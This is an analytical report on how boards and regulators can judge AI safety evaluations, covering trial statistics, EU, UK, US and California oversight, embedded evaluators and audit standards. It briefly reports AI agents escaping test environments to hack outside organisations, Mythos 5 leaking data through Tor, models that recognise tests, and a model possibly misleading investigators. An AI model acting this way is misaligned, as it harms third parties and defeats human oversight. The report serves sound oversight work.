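Pre-specification is the easiest part of drug trial practice to copy. Before a test, an AI company can write down the number of attempts, the token budget, the pass mark and what it will do if the model fails. This takes little effort, and directors can compare the plan with the final report without any statistical training. Recording dissent in writing is almost as easy. At the FDA, Massie's objection stayed on record because he had signed a review, and a board could ask for a similar document from anyone on the testing team who disagreed with a recommendation.

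Access to the underlying data would also help. AI testers have an advantage because an evaluator with access to a model can often repeat a test in days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes more patients to risk. AI companies can also run thousands of attempts, while a drug maker might struggle to recruit a hundred patients.

A monitoring committee is harder to adapt to AI evaluations. The FDA notes that a committee may be impractical for a short trial, which could end before the members have anything useful to discuss, and many AI evaluations finish overnight. Some drug sponsors have a single committee oversee a whole development programme, and this arrangement would probably suit AI better. The committee would follow a model through its successive versions, so it would know if the company had tested five versions and reported results for only one. Several people have proposed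 something similar for AI companies.

The law requires a drug sponsor to provide substantial evidence that its product works, and an unproven drug normally stays off the market. The White House Accord creates no such default for AI models. If a test is inconclusive, a company can release the model unless its own policy or a law elsewhere forbids it. Stopping boundaries would do little good without agreement on what should happen when the evidence doesn't reach them.

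Drug statistics also depend on there being a population of patients. Researchers enrol people with a disease, assign them to groups at random, and apply the result to similar people. AI testers have no list of future attacks to sample from, and attackers can change their methods once they learn which ones fail. A board therefore learns less about real networks from a confidence interval based on ten simulated ones than a doctor learns about the next patient from an equally narrow interval in a good trial.

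The dose in a drug trial is roughly comparable to elicitation in an AI evaluation. The VIGOR trial gave patients twice the highest dose of Vioxx approved for long-term use, which made it more likely to expose any harm that depends on the dose. Similarly, a large token budget makes a hacking test more likely to expose dangerous abilities. But a doctor can tell patients not to exceed a dose, while an AI company often can't control how much computing power a determined attacker will use, especially if someone steals the model.

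Drugs also change much less than AI models do. A tablet sold ten years after approval should contain the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, so the evidence still applies. An AI company may retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks. After each change, the old results may no longer hold, and a full set of new tests may take longer than the company is willing to wait.

Finally, a drug trial can hide from patients which treatment they are getting. Patients who guess correctly may report their symptoms differently, but guessing won't change a blood test result much. An AI model that recognises a test could change the behaviour the testers are measuring, and a placebo group wouldn't prevent that.

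## Can AI regulators check the results themselves?

FDA statisticians can repeat a drug company's main calculation because they have the data on each patient. Few AI authorities can do the same. To check a company's result, an authority needs the legal power to demand the evidence or the ability to run its own trials, and ideally both. The table compares the main authorities in Europe and the United States.

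| Authority | What it receives | What it may demand | Does it run its own tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks and model reports from companies that follow the EU code | Documents, information and access to models | The law allows it to |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models, some before release, under voluntary agreements | Nothing | Yes, routinely |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models, under voluntary agreements | Nothing | Yes |
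| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No regular safety reports | Documents and testimony, in consumer protection cases | This is not its role |
| California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Little beyond those reports | No |

Staff numbers are harder to compare. AISI had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists evaluation methods and systemic risks among the panel's subjects,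 but doesn't give the number of technical staff in the AI Office. The panel's members serve two-year terms as advisers, so they add expertise but not necessarily many hours of work.

The EU code of practice suggests that a testing team needs at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and it names four risks that companies must always consider. Testing one model for all four would therefore take a team about 80 working days. If five companies each released four major models a year, a regulator would need about seven full-time teams to repeat every evaluation. It would need far fewer if it checked only a few results, as tax authorities do.

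### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can order a company to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the Scientific Panel. It can also require access to the model. The panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert about a risk.

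When a result is imprecise, access to the model and the test matters more than documents. If a model succeeds in 14 of 100 attempts, for example, an official may be unsure whether its true success rate is below a 20% threshold. With access, the official could run another 300 attempts.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information, as well as for failing to control a risk.

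The first formal investigations will probably be about escapes from tests rather than the tests' statistics. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

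The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers had already contested that reading when the inquiries became public. The dispute affects more than these two cases because companies run many of their most dangerous tests before release. If the exemption covers such tests, the Office could still ask for the results once a model is on the market, but it would have less say over how the company ran them.

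### What the EU code requires of an evaluation

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets the standard for the full evaluations that companies must carry out before putting a model on the market. Lighter tests during development don't have to meet that standard.

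The appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the result is as accurate as possible for the test itself. The code's glossary gives examples of how to show this, including "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical significance and power, but it doesn't define "large enough". An official therefore has good grounds to ask for the sample size and the power, but no number to hold the company to. A company could argue that 100 attempts were enough, and the official would need to know that this depends on how close the score is to the threshold.

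Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company could show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Results must also be reproducible. One suggested way to show this is to give the AI Office enough of the test data, code and elicitation methods to rerun the test.

The code is stricter about elicitation. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the chance that a test understates what a model can do, or that the model deceives the testers. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage, and they must test the model with tools like those its users will have. Testing teams should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers to look for software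 faults that could lower the score. An official could use these requirements to challenge the invented company that stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens, because a serious attacker could easily use more.

According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published nothing about elicitation. They did not necessarily break the code, because companies need to publish only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of their results. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office can therefore return to an old result when a later one casts doubt on it.

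Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones after a proper search or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, a company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error.

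That is a strict requirement if the Office applies it literally. Suppose both models succeed in about 15% of attempts, and the Office regards a difference of 2 percentage points as negligible. With 100 attempts per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. The company would need about 2,450 attempts per model to reduce it to 2 points. An official who didn't know this might accept similar scores from small tests and exempt the new model from outside evaluation, even though those tests couldn't rule out a meaningful difference.

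### What AISI learned by running the trials

AISI has the opposite problem from the AI Office. It is a research organisation within a UK government department, and its access to unreleased models depends on companies' agreement. But it employs people who build tests, run them and read the transcripts, and it publishes statistical tools for other evaluators. One of these, optstop, keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

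In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who saw only "30%" could not have known how few attempts it was based on. AISI also reported that the model averaged 22 of the attack's 32 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. This suggested that a modest improvement could raise the success rate a lot.

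AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

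Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence despite the small sample. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the model's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)). If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run counts as a failure, the interval for its success rate is 65% to 99%, but that would not change any sensible decision. However, an official who saw only the scores would have missed several things AISI knew.

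A configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the extra access was not enough on its own, although AISI noted that this model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

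The success rates also could not show that GPT-6.2 Astra was an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, since both were perfect, but the median successful run cost about $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one. An authority that tracked only success rates would have recorded no change, although an attacker with a fixed budget could now make about two and a half times as many attempts. The EU code, for the separate purpose of setting companies' own security standards, describes a serious criminal group as one that might spend up to €1 million on a single operation. At $168 a run, that would pay for more than 5,000 attempts.

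AISI's researchers also learned how the models had succeeded. Both Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. This matters to officials because companies can defend against known techniques by checking for them, but original ones are harder to anticipate.

Even AISI's knowledge has limits. All the runs attacked one network, Zero Energy, so they are weak evidence about any other. It had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI also described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. It tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released version. An official deciding whether to object to a release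 would also need evidence about the safeguards.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", its highest level for hacking ability, in the model's system card, and AISI concluded that its own test results supported that rating. Agreement like this makes OpenAI's other cybersecurity claims somewhat more credible. It is weaker evidence about claims that a model lacks an ability, because a company has more reason to be satisfied with a low score.

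Running dangerous tests also creates risks. CyberScoop reported that AISI discovered Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in July 2026 after noticing unusual data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI has since tightened its security, and it kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs. Any regulator that starts its own testing will need security specialists as well as statisticians.

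### The United States: testing without power, power without testing

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has the technical role in the US federal government. It is part of NIST, which published the report on benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, so it has access to statistical expertise. It has often worked with AISI. The two tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and in 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

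Companies take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily. The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for confidential government reviews of frontier models before release, but doesn't require companies to submit their models. As of September, the government had not published the framework for these reviews.

Voluntary testing can also mislead people about the industry. If companies tend to submit the models they feel confident about, the results will look better than they would if every model were tested. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing how many models companies declined to submit, even without naming them.

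Authorities don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Authorities can therefore use open models to estimate how soon an ability found in a closed model will be available to everyone, including people the closed model's developer would have blocked.

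Unlike CAISI, the FTC has the legal power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to produce evidence. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

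These demands could cover the statistics behind a safety claim. The FTC has long expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. If a company told customers that its model could not help with a biological attack, the agency could ask how many prompts it had tried and whether anyone had objected to the conclusion. But the FTC would be deciding whether the company had misled its customers, probably months after the release, and a company that is honest about a weak test can still release a dangerous model.

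If CAISI and the FTC worked together, CAISI's testers could tell the FTC which records to ask for, and the FTC could compel a company to provide them. However, companies might then cooperate less with CAISI, because a bad result in a voluntary test could become evidence in a legal case.

### California: can a state verify what it receives?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, large developers' reports summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity or national security.

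Cal OES, whose usual work includes wildfires and earthquakes, receives information that the public doesn't. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whereas companies that follow the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws, but Cal OES publishes an anonymised annual summary.

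The law's supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The best recent defence of it is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public unprotected. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES, though the argument doesn't depend on their neutrality.

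Critics think SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law creates no dedicated regulator, gives no body binding regulatory authority, and divides responsibility among several bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law gives officials no emergency powers, so California might not be able to respond under it even if disclosures revealed an imminent catastrophe. The group campaigns for stronger AI regulation and was judging SB 53 as a federal standard, which is a higher bar than one for a state's first attempt.

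The critics have the better case on verification, as the invented test of ten networks shows. Suppose a company writes in its transparency report that its model succeeded in 3% of network attacks and was below the threshold. The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the 3% is correct, and the company can satisfy the reporting requirement with a summary that leaves out the results for each network.

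SB 53 protects employees who disclose certain dangers, so an engineer who thought the 3% was misleading would have somewhere to report it. This may be the law's most useful check on a bad summary, but it depends on someone being willing to come forward. Singer and colleagues also accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. Two later California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with independent auditors who might do some of this work.

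New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which addresses one of the complaints about California's SB 53. The office will be more clearly responsible for reading companies' disclosures, but that won't help much unless it hires people who can tell a strong result from a weak one.

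The Stanford analysis rates SB 53 only "partial" on transparency, because companies must disclose a lot but the law has no way to verify that readers understand it. This criticism applies well beyond California. The Royal Statistical Society recommended in 2026 that regulators build up their statistical capacity, which would address part of the problem. A statistician at Cal OES would notice at once that a 3% success rate had no sample size or breakdown by network. The company could still decline to provide them, whereas the AI Office in Brussels could back the same request with the threat of a fine.

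## Can auditors and outside evaluators do the reading for them?

A board or regulator that can't judge a safety evaluation can turn to internal auditors, assurance firms or technical evaluators. All three offer to check AI companies' safety work, but only technical evaluators routinely interpret the results of model tests.

Internal auditors check whether a company's procedures for managing risk work. They are usually employees, but they report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. Assurance firms check similar procedures from outside, often so that customers can trust a supplier's security. These firms are usually paid by the company they examine, and many of their staff trained in accountancy or information security. Technical evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, design tests, run them on models and interpret the results.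 Some charge fees, while METR depends mainly on donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

In the invented test of ten computer networks, an internal auditor could confirm that the testing team had followed its plan and told the safety staff about the late hacking tools. An assurance firm could confirm that the logs were complete and unaltered. Both might find nothing wrong, but a technical evaluator would be more likely to notice that all three break-ins were on one network, and could rerun the test with the new tools.

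### The case for internal audit

Outside testers mostly examine models, but many failures begin elsewhere in a company, for example with weak access controls or a flawed approval process. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that internal auditors could cover these risks and give boards more reliable information about them. Companies that follow the EU code must already make someone responsible for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or its equivalent, though the code lets them choose who does the checking.

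Internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as security and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues conclude that audits of the model provide the most direct evidence of danger. But these audits cost the most, go out of date fastest and require scarce specialists. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work on systems, and audits of company decision-making need little technical expertise. Internal audit is therefore easiest to set up where it requires the least statistical skill.

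Model audits also need to be frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases came about every 110 days, so an annual audit could describe a model that the company had already replaced three times.

A company can make up for the shortage of skills by having its head of audit hire outside specialists for particular reviews. The head of audit could bring in a statistician to examine a disputed result without the testing team's agreement. The arrangement depends on the head of audit's independence, and Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 warning that such independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

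### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access inside an AI company as an employee. Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in autumn 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require redactions.

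METR published its first findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval did not reflect the uncertainty about which analysis was best. When METR analysed the data in other plausible ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A director who saw only the main result could reasonably infer that the pace had risen by at least half.

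The figure of 1.9 also reflects all causes of faster progress, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If that share applies to the increase over the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. A board comparing the estimate with the threshold would still need to know about METR's guess.

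METR could also compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR worked out from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. With so much uncertainty, 1.97 cannot be distinguished from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

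METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A board without a statistician needs an outsider to examine a report's evidence critically, as METR (2026) had already done with Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about staff's use of the model had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

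The public can check much less of the evidence than outside evaluators can. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

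These terms are still better than some earlier ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needed the participating companies' approval before publishing any non-public information.

### OpenAI's assessors and the Evaluator Forum's conditions

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

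Apollo Research had already worked on OpenAI's models. Its *Scheming research* describes how it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Four organisations with different methods may catch problems that one would miss. But if each has its own scope, some risks may go unexamined, so directors should ask for a list of them.

Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, had published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

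- Evaluators control what they write and have no significant other business with the company. Their pay does not depend on their findings.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with one another and with staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board, and redactions are limited in time and purpose.
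- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Direct contact between evaluators and the board could do the most to help directors understand test results. An evaluator could tell them that a score came from a small sample or a poor scaffold before managers reduced it to "below threshold". The letter also partly defines evaluators' independence, which the White House Accord leaves undefined.

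The Forum would let companies redact information to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, among other things. Anthropic could argue that information useful to competitors qualifies, while a critic could reply that almost anything about a model might help a competitor. Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, which would benefit if companies had to hire several evaluators on these terms.

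### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR also has few staff for the task, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

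Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Even with those powers, the 65 or so examiners stationed at JPMorgan overlooked breaches of its risk limits. Six METR employees would find it harder to cover a whole company, and Anthropic could end their access if it disliked the results.

METR publicly rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and questioned a central claim in the next, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly with AI companies to criticise them. However, neither criticism is known to have delayed a release, so the record doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to one that did. Few people can test frontier models, which partly explains METR's ties to the industry and makes it harder for a board to find a qualified assessor without such ties.

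### A $400,000 investigation

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack using about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

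At one minute per message, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read the messages alone. That is roughly as much labour as METR's whole eleven-week assessment at Anthropic. AI made a quick investigation possible, but Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objected that the field was using flawed tools to make up for a serious lack of human time.

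A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied about what it read or deliberately given them a misleading picture. OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its main funder and the supplier of the model that did the reading.

The funding is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. The $400,000 is less than 1% of the $71 million that METR had recently raised, so METR could have paid for this investigation itself, though not for one after every incident. Replacing the model that read the records would be harder. OpenAI might refuse to give a competitor's model access to its internal records. METR could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models.

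Investigators can at least measure how much a model misses when it reads the records. They could hide 30 messages describing known misconduct among the records and count how many the model reports. If it found all 30, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the share it misses. This works like a positive control and has a similar weakness, because a model that recognised the planted messages could report them and still conceal the real ones.

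### Who will qualify as an auditor in California?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering.

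Neither law lists statistics among the required skills. Under SB 813, the agency is to consider whether an organisation employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", and applicants must describe the metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency could therefore write adequate sample sizes and confidence intervals into its criteria, but it would need someone who knows enough statistics to set those requirements. SB 813 requires it to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

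*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires each audit team to collectively have the skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. Auditors must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, which is the closest the bill comes to a statistical requirement. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards, which also require competence but were developed mainly for other work.

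Both laws define a covered audit as one that examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. As under the Accord, an auditor could apparently approve the controls without judging the test results. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious draft of the bill from June, under which the state would have considered whether an organisation could verify that a model had reached an appropriate level of risk.

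Every audit report under AB 1405 must describe its limitations, which may be the most useful rule for a board. The auditor has to list anything within the audit's scope that nobody assessed, and any important gaps in evidence or access. A director can read that list without statistical training. The law also bans auditors from reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during an audit.

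SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as voluntary. The software trade association BSA objected that the state was creating a category of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed audits or what those audits should examine. The objection has some merit because methods are still changing. But the delay until 2028 gives the state time to learn, and companies are already hiring evaluators without any common standard. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive she expected more required audits to follow.

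### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after looking at very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors show this difference by giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

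The proposal recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier companies. It says the leading companies should aim for level 2 soon, where auditors would have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

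A director could use the level to judge how far to trust an audit, but not how precise the tests were. Even auditors with excellent access might have only 14 successes in 100 attempts to go on, so their report would need to include the confidence interval as well as the level.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

A board that hires an evaluator still has to read the evaluator's opinion. Directors who can't tell a strong test from a weak one may not be able to judge the strength of an opinion either. They could also mistake an opinion about controls for one about the model. METR's findings on Anthropic illustrate the difficulty, since directors had to make sense of a low risk, a threshold the company might have crossed and an estimate with several ranges.

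Defenders of auditing can reply that investors manage well enough with company accounts, although few of them could check the figures either. Auditors give their conclusions in a standard form with four possible opinions. Most large companies receive an unqualified opinion every year, so readers can recognise any other opinion as a warning without knowing much accounting. The table applies the same four opinions to the invented company's claim that its model succeeds in less than 20% of attacks.

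| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The model succeeded in 56 of 400 attempts, with a realistic attacker's budget and successful positive controls |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The result was the same, but the team used its best tools in only some of the attempts |
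| Adverse | The accounts are misleading | A larger token budget raised the success rate to 30% |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacked the evidence to reach an opinion | The model succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts, so its true rate could be above or below 20% |

Audit opinions work in finance because auditors and companies share detailed accounting rules. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules for choosing a scaffold, a token budget or a sample size. In Starace's tests, the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points, so two competent evaluators could give opposite opinions on the same model and both defend their methods.

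Financial auditors also decide how large an error must be to matter, which they call materiality. A common starting point is about 5% of pre-tax profit. AI tests have no similar convention. An error of two percentage points might be trivial in a test for rude replies but unacceptable in a test for help with a biological weapon. A board would have to set the acceptable error for each danger, ideally before the test.

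Somebody also has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit listed companies and can punish poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's agency will be able to investigate misconduct and remove auditors from its register, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to inspect their work routinely.

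Even then, an audit opinion on an AI model would go out of date sooner than one on financial accounts, because accounts describe a year that has ended and AI models keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For the invented company, one assumption would be that attackers use no more tokens per attempt than were tested. If the price of tokens fell, attackers might use more, and the opinion could expire.

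## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Companies could present safety results more clearly, report them more fully, or set the decision rule before testing. Boards could recruit members who can interpret the evidence. Other fields have tried all four remedies. Randomised trials support some of them, but studies of expert directors have conflicting results. Almost none of the evidence comes from AI companies.

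### Counts instead of probabilities

*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) gives the example of a region where 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of women without cancer. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, 60% of them thought the answer was between 80% and 90%.

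The problem is easier with counts. Of every 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and nine of them, roughly one in ten, have cancer. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. Each count already reflects how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add and divide.

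*Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998) tested natural frequencies on 48 doctors in Munich and Düsseldorf. The doctors solved 10% of the problems correctly when the figures were given as probabilities and 46% when they were given as natural frequencies. Medical students improved by a similar amount, from 7% to 45%, in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. A systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, cites five studies, three of them randomised, in which natural frequencies led to more accurate answers.

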